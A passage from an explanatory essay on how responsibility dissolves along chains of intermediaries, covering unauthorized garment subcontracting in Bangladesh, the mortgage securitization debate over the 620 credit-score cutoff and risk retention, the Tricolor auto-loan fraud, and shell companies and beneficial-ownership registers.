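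Orders for well-known brands were 8 percentage points, or 22%, less likely to leave the approved factory. This fits the idea that companies behave differently when they have more to lose, as those with famous brands do. When the *Sunday Times* reported in 2020 that workers making clothes for the online brand Boohoo were earning less than the minimum wage, the company said that the factory was not a direct supplier. It still lost more than €1.5 billion in market value, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Lesser-known labels that sell through department stores are much less exposed to this kind of loss, and they placed nearly 98% of the orders in the data.

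Factories were no more likely to subcontract garments outside their speciality. They were more likely to subcontract orders with longer lead times, although many suppliers blame rushed deadlines for subcontracting. An order with six months to delivery was 18% more likely to be subcontracted than the average order. Caro and colleagues suggest that long lead times mark simple garments, such as plain T-shirts, which small informal workshops can make. Managers may also forget an order placed long ago until its deadline is close. Only 5% of the orders had a lead time of six weeks or less, so the data cover few of the rushed fashion orders that suppliers complain about most.

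The researchers then tested whether a buyer could have predicted the subcontracting. They fitted simple models to the earlier orders and used them to predict which later orders would be subcontracted, repeating the test with four different cutoff dates.

| What the model had to go on | Later orders predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it assumed that no order was subcontracted) | 48–62% |
| Details of the order, such as price, size, lead time and brand | 51–67% |
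| Those details and the factory's past rate of subcontracting | 82–85% |
| Those details and whether the factory subcontracted its previous order | 92–94% |

A separate model, using only observable characteristics, correctly predicted 63% to 80% of the time whether suppliers with no recorded history would subcontract at all.

The results cover eight months of one middleman's orders in one line of business, and Caro and colleagues decline to generalise to the industry. They could not see what else the factories were making or who the subcontractors were. Eight months is too short to learn seasonal patterns, and the subcontracting rate rose to about half towards the end. Major brands placed only 2.2% of the orders, roughly 700, so the study is much better evidence about obscure labels than about companies like Primark or Benetton.

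### Testing the claim of ignorance

Caro and colleagues argue that buyers could have anticipated most unauthorized subcontracting and taken steps to prevent it. Their argument is most convincing for the middleman, whose employees were visiting the workshops. For a brand, it depends on having the factory's past record, because models that used only the details of the order caught just 20% to 30% of subcontracted orders. In this line of business, no such record existed until after the collapse. A brand that wanted one would have had to ask the middleman to start keeping it, which would have taken little effort because suppliers were already telling the quality checkers when they subcontracted.

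The American test for willful blindness requires a belief that something is highly probable and a deliberate effort to avoid confirming it. By that test, the evidence is weaker than the study's title implies. If a brand had used the model that includes the factory's history, the published error rates imply that about four in five of the orders it flagged had gone to an unauthorized workshop. A brand that saw the flag and placed the order anyway could hardly deny believing that subcontracting was highly probable. If it then told the middleman to stop collecting addresses, it would probably meet both parts of the test.

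But a brand that never ran such a model can truthfully say it had no belief about the order. The pattern in the data would then show negligence at most.

A brand can know that an order has left the approved factory without knowing that anyone is in danger. Caro and colleagues treat unauthorized subcontracting as a sign of increased risk, but they note that some unapproved workshops may have reasonable conditions and lack only the certificate, which is cumbersome to get. Their model predicts where the clothes will go, and they say it would be better still to predict safety breaches or disasters. Evidence of subcontracting would therefore not be enough for a prosecutor to prove that a brand was willfully blind to a hazard such as a locked gate. The prosecutor would also need evidence about the hazard itself.

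Under Thompson's standard, people can be blamed if they should have expected failures of this kind. This is harder on the brands, and it seems the better standard for assigning blame outside a criminal court. By 2013, according to a New York Times report cited by Caro and colleagues, more than 1,800 Bangladeshi garment workers had died in workplace disasters over a decade, mostly in unauthorized factories. A buyer who knew this and gave a supplier an unusually low-priced order without asking where the sewing would happen cannot use the excuse that nobody told them. That excuse had some merit before the Tazreen fire, but much less by the time Rana Plaza collapsed five months later.

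### Whether the trade could do without the workshops

Many Western brands formally ban unauthorized subcontracting and say that policing their approved factories will prevent another Rana Plaza. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly challenged this in *Business as Usual Is Not an Option* (2014), a report for New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights about indirect sourcing, in which Bangladeshi manufacturers pass work to smaller, unregistered factories. The center's *Subcontracting in the Supply Chain* (2015) restated the argument that virtually all the global brands benefit from subcontracting, because without it they could not buy such volumes from Bangladesh at the prices they pay. It concluded that eliminating the practice is neither economically feasible nor desirable.

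If that is right, a brand's ban on subcontracting does little to change where the work is done, but it gives the brand considerable protection, because the brand can cite it after a disaster as proof that it did not consent. The brand need not intend this. The principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiment never had to order anyone to be selfish, and a buyer who forbids subcontracting but pays a price that requires it gets cheap shirts in much the same way.

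The order data only partly support this argument. Low prices did make subcontracting more likely, but a 25% cut raised the rate by only 3.3 percentage points, and 128 of the 226 factories, which handled more than a third of the orders, used no unauthorized workshops. However, Caro and colleagues measured each price against what the same factory had earned for similar garments over the previous year. If a factory's prices had always been too low to cover safe production, this measure would show no price pressure, and the effect would be attributed to the factory's general habits. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly's argument is about that permanent level of prices, so the study can neither confirm nor refute it. Testing it would take data on what safe production costs in each factory, which Caro and colleagues did not have.

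Suppliers mostly blame the buyers. In an International Labour Organization survey that Caro and colleagues cite, most suppliers thought that 30% to 50% of their orders allowed too little time, and 31% turned to subcontracting. Suppliers rarely refuse an order because they fear the buyer won't come back. *Remembering Rana Plaza*, written by a Bangladeshi manufacturer for FashionUnited on the anniversary in April 2026, argues that the larger export factories have become much safer since 2013, helped by enforceable inspections under the Accord, a safety agreement. It also argues that suppliers cannot be expected to absorb the cost of higher standards while buyers keep reducing their margins, and that smaller subcontracting units still carry risk. The writer sells to brands and has an interest in higher prices, though admitting the risk in smaller units goes against the industry's interest.

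Caro and colleagues are closer to the New York center's position than to the brands' bans. They regard subcontracting as a normal practice that becomes a problem when the buyer loses track of the order and it lands in an unsafe factory. They recommend making it easier for small workshops to get onto the authorized list, avoiding sharp price cuts, and helping factories plan their work so that they run out of capacity less often. They suggest that buyers of fashion items copy Zara, the Spanish retailer, which deliberately runs below full capacity. They also propose software that would flag risky orders before a buyer places them, but they see a difficulty with it. The suppliers in the study spoke freely because nothing happened to them when they did. Once buyers start using the answers to decide who gets the next order, a factory that depends on unauthorized workshops has a reason to stop telling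 the quality checker where the clothes are.

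## Mortgage securitization and the rule that sellers keep part of the risk

Unlike garment subcontracting, which hid where the sewing took place, the American mortgage chain of the 2000s left a record of who had lent how much to whom. But most of the people who approved the loans were paid before anyone could tell whether the borrowers would repay them.

### How a loan reached a pension fund

Suppose that in 2006 a hairdresser borrows $200,000 to buy a house. She has missed payments in the past, so she gets a subprime loan, the kind made to people with poor credit histories. A broker takes her application, finds a lender and earns a fee when the loan closes.

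The lender puts up the money, charges her an upfront percentage and closing costs, then sells the loan. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York guide, gives the example of a lender that sells loans with a face value of $100 million for $102 million. The buyer pays the extra $2 million because it expects to collect the interest. At that rate, the lender makes $4,000 on the hairdresser's loan, in addition to its fees.

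The lender has to finance the loan until it is sold. A bank can use its deposits, but many subprime lenders had none and borrowed from a warehouse lender, a bank that accepts unsold mortgages as security. The warehouse lender might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages, a discount known as a haircut. For the hairdresser's loan, it would supply $180,000, and the mortgage lender would put in $20,000 of its own money and get it back at the sale.

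An arranger, often an investment bank, buys mortgages from the lender and gathers thousands of them into a pool. It checks the lender's finances and standards, settles the structure of the deal with the rating agencies, and sells the pool to a trust, a legal entity that exists only to own the loans. The trust pays for the loans by issuing securities, which the arranger sells to investors. Because the trust owns the loans, if the lender or the arranger goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot claim them. The sale to the trust also frees both firms from losses on the loans, unless the lender made false statements about them.

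The trust has no staff, so it hires a servicer to collect the payments. The servicer earns a flat percentage of the outstanding balance, which it takes out of each month's receipts before the investors get anything. If the hairdresser falls behind, the servicer advances her missing interest to the trust and pays her property tax and insurance, then recovers these costs when it sells the house. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that the servicer has a reason to inflate its expenses and delay foreclosure, because its income grows the longer a loan stays on its books. An investor who monitored the servicer would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all the other investors.

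The chain ends with an investor such as the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, which Ashcraft and Schuermann use as their case study. Such funds hire asset managers and often allow them to buy only securities with a high enough credit rating. A manager who wants to beat rivals then looks for the highest return within each rating grade, and mortgage securities paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating. Ashcraft and Schuermann remark that the higher return should have been a clue to the risk.

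| Party | What it earns, and when | What it may know that the next party does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | A fee when the loan closes | How vague the hairdresser was about her income |
| Lender | Fees at closing and $4,000 at the sale | Which documents it decided not to ask for |
| Arranger | Fees and any premium when the securities sell | Which loans looked doubtful when it checked the pool |
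| Servicer | A share of the balance every month | Why she has stopped paying |
| Investor | Interest and principal, over many years | Nothing about her beyond the figures for the pool |

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) describes this loss as a difference between hard and soft information. A credit score is hard information, which a lender can put in a contract and send to a buyer. A loan officer's sense that an applicant will soon lose her job is soft information, and gathering it takes effort that the buyer cannot see. A lender has a reason to make that effort if it plans to keep the loan, but if it plans to sell, it will get the same price either way.

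Lenders sold a larger share of their subprime loans as the market grew. In 2001 they made $190 billion of these loans, and new subprime securities equaled 46% of that amount. In 2006 they made $600 billion, and new securities equaled 75%.

### Promises to buy back bad loans

Buyers understood the danger and asked for protection. Lenders made contractual promises, called representations and warranties, about the borrower and how the loan had been approved, and they had to buy back any loan for which these promises turned out to be false. Some contracts also required lenders to take back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, according to Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. On paper, these clauses gave the lender a stake in loans it had sold.

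In practice, the lender's stake was limited to its capital. Suppose the hairdresser's stated income was false and the lender has to buy back the loan for $200,000, but the house will now sell for only $120,000. The lender loses $80,000, which is the premium on 20 loans. If one loan in 20 comes back at that loss, the lender loses everything it earned from selling loans, and it may have little other capital because its business was to sell the loans it owned.

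The demands also tend to come at the same time. When house prices fall, more borrowers default, more buyers search the files for false statements, and the warehouse lender starts to doubt the value of the mortgages it holds as security. A mortgage lender with $1 billion of unsold loans and a 10% haircut has $100 million of its own money tied up in them. If the warehouse lender raises the haircut to 20%, the mortgage lender must immediately find another $100 million.

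Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute much of the failure of dozens of specialised mortgage lenders in the first half of 2007 to demands of this kind. New Century, which had made $51.6 billion of subprime loans in 2006, more than any lender except HSBC, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. Anyone holding its promise to buy back a bad loan then had to queue with its other creditors. The promise failed in the same conditions that made people need it. (Whether the law should let a borrower pursue whoever owns her loan now is a separate matter.)

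Buyers also did not always check the loans themselves. Ashcraft and Schuermann argue that carelessness spread from investors back to lenders. Asset managers who relied on ratings did not examine the loan pools, so arrangers had less reason to examine the lenders, and lenders who expected no examination could approve almost anyone. In March 2008 they still doubted that more regulation was necessary, because they thought the market was already correcting itself, but two years later Congress decided that it was necessary.

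### The dispute over a credit score of 620

Proving that selling loans made lenders careless is difficult because the loans they sold differed in many ways from the ones they kept, and defaults rose when house prices fell, regardless of who owned the loans. To get around this, Keys and colleagues looked for a point at which loans became easier to sell while the borrowers stayed the same.

Keys and colleagues focused on a credit score of 620. The FICO score summarizes a person's borrowing history as a number, usually between 500 and 800, and a higher number means less risk. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued guidelines advising caution with borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the number as a rule of thumb. If so, a lender could more easily sell a mortgage whose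 borrower scored 621 than one whose borrower scored 619, although the two borrowers are almost equally likely to repay.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006, focusing on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. Pools contained more than twice as many of these loans with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted at a higher rate within two years. In the 2008 draft, the gap is about one percentage point, or 20% of the average default rate of 5%. Their summary of the version for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives a relative gap of 10% to 25%.

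Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders screened loans less carefully when they expected to sell them. Their result for fully documented loans, where the cutoff was 600, supports this. Lenders again sold twice as many loans just above the cutoff as just below it, but default rates were about the same on both sides. When the file already contains proof of income and assets, a lender has less soft information to neglect.

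Bubb and Kaufman argue that Keys and colleagues reversed cause and effect. In their account, lenders adopted the 620 cutoff themselves, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required them to in the 1990s and because the number was then built into the software that lenders use to approve loans. Lenders examined applicants below 620 more closely, so fewer bad loans got through there. Defaults would therefore jump at 620 even if no lender ever sold a loan.

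Bubb and Kaufman's 2009 version uses a simple model to show why a lender would behave like this. Examining an applicant thoroughly costs a fixed fraction *c* of the loan and exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. If the applicant has probability *x* of repaying, the examination prevents a loss with probability (1 − *x*)*s*. A default in the model loses the whole loan, so examining is worthwhile only when (1 − *x*)*s* is greater than *c*, that is, when *x* is below 1 − *c*/*s*.

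Suppose that examining a borrower costs $2,000 on a $200,000 loan, or 1%, and catches one future defaulter in five. The lender then examines only borrowers whose probability of repayment is below a cutoff of 95%. Just above the cutoff, 5% of borrowers default. Just below it, the lender rejects a fifth of the future defaulters, so the default rate among those it accepts is about 4%. Defaults therefore jump by about a quarter at the cutoff, which is in the upper part of Keys and colleagues' range, even though this lender has kept every loan.

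With these numbers the lender rejects only 1% of applicants just below the line, far too few to halve the number of loans. Part of the explanation may be that lenders asked people below 620 for proof of income. A borrower who supplied it would still get a loan but would drop out of the low-documentation group. Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans with low documentation does jump at 620.

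They then tested the two explanations on data from another company, Lender Processing Services, which include both loans that lenders kept and loans that they sold. Keys and colleagues' main database covers only sold loans, so it cannot be used to check whether lenders sold a larger share above 620. Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate both jump at 620 and again at 660, but the share sold does not. The number of loans that lenders kept also jumps at 620. Bubb and Kaufman point out that, by Keys and colleagues' method, one could use that jump to argue that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

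### The rejoinders

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two markets. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans to safer borrowers, and private buyers bought subprime loans. Keys and colleagues argued that combining them hid a jump in the share of loans sold, which existed only among low-documentation loans in the private market.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answer, in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, that the markets overlapped. Of the loans in their sample that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 18% belonged to one of those companies at one time and to a private pool at another. They also found the jump in defaults, with no matching jump in the share sold, among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, loans too large for those companies to buy, and loans from 2008 and 2009, when the private market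 had collapsed.

They object to studying low-documentation loans separately, because asking for documents is itself a way of checking a borrower. Sorting loans by how carefully lenders checked borrowers, and then measuring whether lenders checked carefully, is likely to give a biased answer. Their argument also applies to Keys and colleagues' result for fully documented loans, which depends on the same sorting.

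The sizes of the effects are another reason for doubt. In data from a single lender, Keys and colleagues estimated that the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base of over 90%, while defaults rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman call it implausible that such a small change caused such a large one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the lender cares about the share it keeps, which was under 10% and fell by at least a sixth. Still, it is hard to believe that this cut nearly doubled the default rate at a lender that was already selling nine loans out of ten.

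The two sides also disagree about laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in the early 2000s and soon relaxed. Keys and colleagues say the laws made subprime loans harder to sell, and that the jump in defaults at 620 returned quickly after the states relaxed them, which would link the jump to loan sales. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws aimed to reduce defaults directly (Georgia required counselling before some loans) and had no detectable effect on the share of loans sold.

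Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defend the narrower claim that securitization weakened the screening of subprime low-documentation loans. They find this effect through both the share of loans sold and the time it takes to sell a loan, and say lenders became less careful about information they did not have to report to investors. Bubb and Kaufman had already found no economically significant difference in the time to sale at a credit score of 620.

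Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cutoff. If lenders were following instructions to check people below 620 more closely, the jump in defaults is very weak evidence about the effect of selling. Selling may still have had an effect. A lender that sold nine loans in ten on both sides of the line might have been careless on both, and comparing the two sides would not show it. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence on private buyers has also changed. The 2009 version of their paper reports that lenders sold a smaller share of loans below the cutoff in markets without Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while the 2011 version finds no such difference among the largest loans.

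Bubb and Kaufman's more useful finding may be that a powerful buyer can control how sellers further down the chain behave. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used contracts, audits, software and the threat of refusing to do business with a lender to control how carefully lenders checked applicants. Bubb and Kaufman also note that lenders sold 65.3% of new American mortgages by value in 1993, a quiet year, and 67.6% in 2006, a disastrous one. The share sold changed little, but more of the loans were subprime and more went to private buyers, who had less power over lenders than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did.

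### False disclosures, and insiders who lost money

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked whether the hard information was true by comparing what investors were told about each loan with credit bureau records. For about one loan in ten, the disclosures concealed a second mortgage on the same house or described an investor's property as the borrower's home. These loans defaulted far more often than similar loans with accurate disclosures, yet investors did not pay less for the pools that contained them. At least some of the false statements seem to have come from financial firms, because the lender's own records sometimes showed a second mortgage that the disclosure to investors left out.

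Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, also counted inflated appraisals and found at least one warning sign in nearly half the loans they studied. That figure is less certain because they identified inflated appraisals by comparing them with a statistical estimate of what each house was worth.

Misreporting differs from the failure that Keys and colleagues describe. A lender that skips a phone call leaves a gap in the file, and a buyer can at least demand more documents. A false entry looks the same as a true one to everyone later in the chain, and each party that passes it on can truthfully say it relied on the file.

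Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, dispute the idea that insiders knowingly passed bad loans to ignorant investors. Insiders who knew the loans were bad would have had reason to sell their own holdings, but banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which were deep in the mortgage business, kept enormous holdings and were among the biggest losers. Foote, Gerardi and Willen think that almost everyone in the chain expected house prices to keep rising. Lehman Brothers' analysts had worked out in 2005 that a fall in prices would cause severe losses on subprime securities, but they considered one unlikely.

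This is a strong objection to the claim that the chain removed everyone's stake, since several of the largest arrangers had a great deal to lose. But the people who work for a firm may not share its stake. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's volume, or a broker who earns a fee per loan, can do well from a loan that later helps to ruin the bank. False statements could therefore be widespread even though insiders lost heavily. A rule that gives the firm a larger stake would help only if it led the firm to control its staff, and it would do nothing about a shared mistake over house prices.

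### Keeping 5%

Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, requires whoever packages loans for sale to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. This policy, known as risk retention, rests on the view Bubb and Kaufman question, that lenders had been careless because investors bore the losses.

The regulators' rule took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans a year later. It lets the seller choose which 5% to keep. A proportional, or vertical, share is 5% of every class of security, so the seller bears 5% of any loss. A first-loss, or horizontal, share is worth 5% of the whole deal and absorbs losses before other investors do. The seller can also combine the two, and it may not sell or hedge its share for several years.

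The two forms give sellers very different incentives. This example uses a $500 million pool, 5% of which is $25 million, and leaves out the interest that the seller earns on its share.

| Losses on the pool | Loss to a seller with a proportional 5% share | Loss to a seller with a $25 million first-loss share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $20 million |
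| $25 million | $1.25 million | $25 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $25 million |

If losses rise from $10 million to $20 million, a seller with a proportional share loses $0.5 million more, and a seller with a first-loss share loses $10 million more. Suppose the seller can prevent the increase by leaving out a $50 million batch of doubtful loans. At Ashcraft and Schuermann's premium of 2%, it earns $1 million by including them. A seller with a proportional share gains $0.5 million overall by including them, so the rule does not stop it. It would lose money by including them only if it had to keep more than 10% of the pool. A seller with a first-loss share would lose $9 million overall, so it would leave them out.

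The first-loss share has a weakness when losses are high, because the seller loses nothing more once they pass $25 million. If the seller already expects losses of $30 million, its share gives it no reason to avoid adding the worst loans it can find. A seller with a proportional share would still lose five cents of every extra dollar.

Both forms have one clear advantage over the lenders' old promises. The seller has already put its money in, so investors do not have to collect from it later, and its share still absorbs losses if the seller goes bankrupt. But if the broker misled the hairdresser into a loan she could not afford, the seller's loss on its share does not compensate her.

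Sellers in much of the mortgage market do not have to keep any of the risk. The rule exempts pools made up only of qualified mortgages, which are loans that avoid risky features, such as a balance that grows over time, and for which the lender has checked that the borrower can afford the payments. Regulators first proposed to require a 20% deposit as well, then dropped the idea. Pools that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee also satisfy the rule while the two companies remain under federal control, because the companies bear the credit risk.

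The exemption replaces the lender's stake with a check on the borrower. If Keys and colleagues are right that careless lending is worst where documents are missing, the exemption is sensible. Keys, Seru and Vig likewise say that more hard information and closer monitoring can reduce the problem. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin's findings make the exemption less reassuring, since a complete file can contain false information.

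In February 2018 a federal appeals court exempted another large group from the rule, the managers of many funds that buy company loans and issue securities against them. The Loan Syndications and Trading Association, a trade body, had sued the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American securities markets, and the Federal Reserve over the rule's application to these funds. The managers choose loans on the open market, and the funds buy them. The court held that such a manager is not a securitizer under section 941, because it never owns the loans and so cannot transfer them or keep part of their risk. The rule was meant to discipline the choice of loans, which the manager makes, but the statute applies to those who have owned and sold the assets.

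There is less evidence of what the rule achieved than argument for why it was needed. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2020) found that lending was more cautious in pools of commercial property loans subject to the rule. Borrowers owed less relative to the value of the building and had more income to cover their payments, but they also paid higher interest rates. This suggests that keeping part of the risk changes which loans sellers choose, and that borrowers pay part of the cost. Specialists examine these large loans one by one, so the effect on thousands of small loans could well be weaker.

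### Tricolor

Tricolor Holdings, a used-car dealer and lender in the American southwest, is an example of a seller that deceived its buyers even though it had plenty to lose. Daniel Chu founded it in 2007 to lend to people with little or no credit history, many of them immigrants. By 2025 it had about 65 dealerships and over 60,000 outstanding car loans, according to The Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026). Some of its 18 connected entities sold cars, some made loans and some bundled the loans into securities.

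Tricolor got its money from the same kinds of sources as a subprime mortgage lender. It borrowed from banks on warehouse credit lines, then packaged the loans it made and sold bonds to investors. But one group of companies under one chief executive did the work that a broker, a lender and an arranger would have shared in the mortgage chain.

Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025 and began to liquidate, with $1 billion in debt, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). Prosecutors allege that it double pledged loans, promising the same ones to more than one lender, and altered the records of near-worthless loans to meet lenders' requirements. According to the Department of Justice, by August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. If so, more than a third of what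 lenders thought they could seize did not exist. *$1 billion fraud revealed with guilty pleas from subprime auto lender Tricolor* (Neumeister, 2025) reports the authorities' claim that the scheme ran for seven years.

The 5% rule covers bonds backed by car loans, but it could not have made this scheme of pledging the same loan twice unprofitable in the short run. If Tricolor sells a $20,000 car loan into one pool and keeps 5% of the risk, it receives $19,000 and has $1,000 at stake. If it then puts the same loan into a second pool on the same terms, it receives another $19,000 and has another $1,000 at stake. Cheating would bring in no extra cash only if the rule made Tricolor keep the full value of the second pledge.

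The extra cash was borrowed, so Tricolor had to pay interest on it. The SEC alleges in its complaint that the scheme obliged Tricolor to pay interest and principal on one loan several times, while it received at most one payment from the customer. According to Investment Executive's *SEC charges trio of Tricolor execs*, the SEC says that the defendants thereby "ensured Tricolor's ultimate collapse". If that is true, the executives' stake in their company's survival did not restrain them. Each new borrowing postponed the collapse, and they may have cared more about that than about limiting the damage.

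JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third also had their own money at risk. They lent to Tricolor and lost heavily, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). They were much closer to the borrower than a pension fund is to a homeowner whose mortgage it has invested in. But a lender that examines only its own list of collateral can confirm that each loan is real and still miss that the same loan is on another lender's list. A shared register of pledged loans would expose these duplicates, and would do more against this kind of fraud than a larger retained share, provided that the borrower did not control what went into it.

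The criminal case has moved faster than the Rana Plaza case. The former chief financial officer, Jerome Kollar, and a finance director, Ameryn Seibold, had pleaded guilty by December 2025, when prosecutors announced charges against Chu and the chief operating officer, David Goodgame. Goodgame pleaded guilty in June 2026, and all three are cooperating. Chu has pleaded not guilty to a new eight-count indictment. The lead charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, carries a sentence of ten years to life. Congress created it after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and prosecutors have rarely used it since. The judge has refused to dismiss that charge, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*.

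Chu's trial is due to begin on 25 January 2027. His lawyers asked the judge to exclude everything that investigators had seized from his electronic devices. One of the four agents who reviewed the material testified that there "wasn't one point of leadership", according to the National Law Review's *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*. *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches* (Cameron, 23 November 2026) reported that the judge had excluded some but not all of the evidence.

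Investors have had less success in finding someone to pay them. They sued JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third, accusing them of ignoring "red flags" while financing Tricolor, but a federal judge dismissed the suit, according to a Reuters report cited in The Western Journal's *Former Tricolor CEO Pleads Not Guilty to Alleged $800 Million Plot* (2026). The SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) announced a civil suit against Chu, Kollar and Seibold in August 2026, in response to a $1.9 billion collapse. Pape's *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud* (2026) reported that, according to the SEC, bond investors are still owed about $945 million. Three executives have admitted their part in the fraud, but the company that owes the money is in liquidation.

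## Shell companies and registers of their real owners

Launderers pass money through a series of accounts and companies to hide where it came from, a technique investigators call layering. As a result, someone who traces a bribe often gets no further than the name of a company, whereas investors who lost money on Tricolor's bonds can name the executives they blame.

### How a trail ends at a company

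Suppose an official takes a $3 million bribe for awarding a road contract. He pays a formation agent, a business that sets up and sells companies, to register company A, which opens the bank account that receives the bribe. Company B, in a second country, owns all the shares in A, and company C, in a third country, owns all the shares in B. C's only director and shareholder is a nominee, a stand-in who lends his name for an annual fee and signs whatever the agent sends him. A private agreement, which nobody files anywhere, obliges the nominee to follow the official's instructions.

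A detective who finds the payment asks the first country's registry who owns A and gets B's name. She then has to ask a second government about B and a third about C. If each request takes eight months, she reaches the nominee after two years. He may truthfully tell her that he has never met the customer. The formation agent may have a copy of the customer's passport, or it may never have asked for one.

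An official who hides behind a chain of shell companies can rebuild it much faster than an investigator can trace it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online. It quotes one agent who advertised a corporation as something to use as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy". Ordinary businesses also own companies across borders, and some hire nominee directors because a country requires a local resident on the board, so the structure alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

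This chain hides the corrupt official's identity, and anyone who sues company A faces a defendant with an empty bank account. The official knows exactly what the money is for, has his fortune and liberty at stake, and could afford to pay compensation. In the garment and mortgage chains, by contrast, a clothing brand may not know where its shirts are made, and a lender may have nothing to lose once it has sold a loan.

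That changes which remedies can work. A garment factory that faced no penalty told the quality checker where the shirts were, but the official will lie on any form that asks who owns company A. Formation agents are less predictable. Some knowingly help criminals, and others resemble the clothing buyers who never asked where their orders went, because agents earn their fees from the customers they are supposed to check.

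### Where the inquiries stopped at Danske Bank

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired a branch in Tallinn, Estonia, in 2007. From then until 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of some 10,000 customers from outside Estonia, according to a 2018 report by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm the bank hired to investigate. Many of these customers came from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and many held their accounts through companies registered elsewhere.

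One customer was Lantana Trade, a limited liability partnership registered in Britain. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading in the Baltic countries, warned managers in Copenhagen about it. Lantana had filed accounts in Britain that described it as dormant, while large sums moved through its bank account in Tallinn.

The British register could not show who was behind such a partnership. The registrar did not check the accounts it received, and until 2016 it did not ask for the names of real owners. A partnership could list two foreign companies as its partners, so an investigator who searched the register found only the names of companies in places that disclosed even less.

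Banks have to identify the people behind their corporate customers, but Wilkinson reported that the branch did not know who really owned Lantana. Bruun & Hjejle found that this failure was common there, and suspected some employees of colluding with customers.

The American banks that handled the branch's dollar payments were one step further from the customers and relied on what Danske told them about its own controls. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. It admitted misleading those banks about its customers and controls, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

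Bruun & Hjejle examined about 6,200 of the riskiest customers and judged the great majority suspicious, but even with access to the bank's files, it could not estimate how much of the €200 billion was criminal. The case identified a party that could pay, but few of the people whose money it was.

Investigators sometimes get around shell companies by finding someone who knows about the scheme. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) recounts the case of Vadim Mikerin, a Russian nuclear executive. American agents suspected him of hiding kickbacks on uranium sales through shell companies and accounts in Latvia, Switzerland and Cyprus. In the autumn of 2014 they used a fake car alarm to lure him out of his office near Washington, then took him to a room hung with diagrams of his alleged dealings and pressed him to work for them undercover. This approach works only when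 investigators already have a suspect, and ownership rules are meant to help them find one.

### The 25% test

Ownership rules typically treat someone as a beneficial owner only if he holds a quarter of a company, directly or through other companies, or controls it in some other way. The usual way to work out an indirect holding is to multiply the shares along the chain.

Suppose Maria owns 60% of Birch, and Birch owns 40% of Cedar. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.40 gives her 24% of Cedar, just under the 25% threshold. If small investors hold the rest, Cedar has no beneficial owner by this test.

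A test of control gives a different result. Maria's 60% of Birch lets her choose its directors, who decide how Birch votes its whole 40% of Cedar. She therefore controls 40% of the votes in Cedar, and can probably choose its board if nobody else has more than a few per cent.

The difference between ownership and control grows as the chain gets longer. In this table's example, one person owns 51% of the first company, which owns 51% of the next, and so on.

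| Companies in the chain | Her share of the last one, by multiplication | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | Yes |
| 3 | 13% | Yes |
| 4 | 7% | Yes |

If a rule only multiplied shares, Maria could drop off the register by adding a third company. A 2024 European Union regulation, which applies from July 2027, closes this gap. It multiplies the shares but also counts anyone who controls a company that holds at least 25% of another. Under that rule, Maria would be a beneficial owner of Cedar because she controls Birch, which holds 40% of Cedar.

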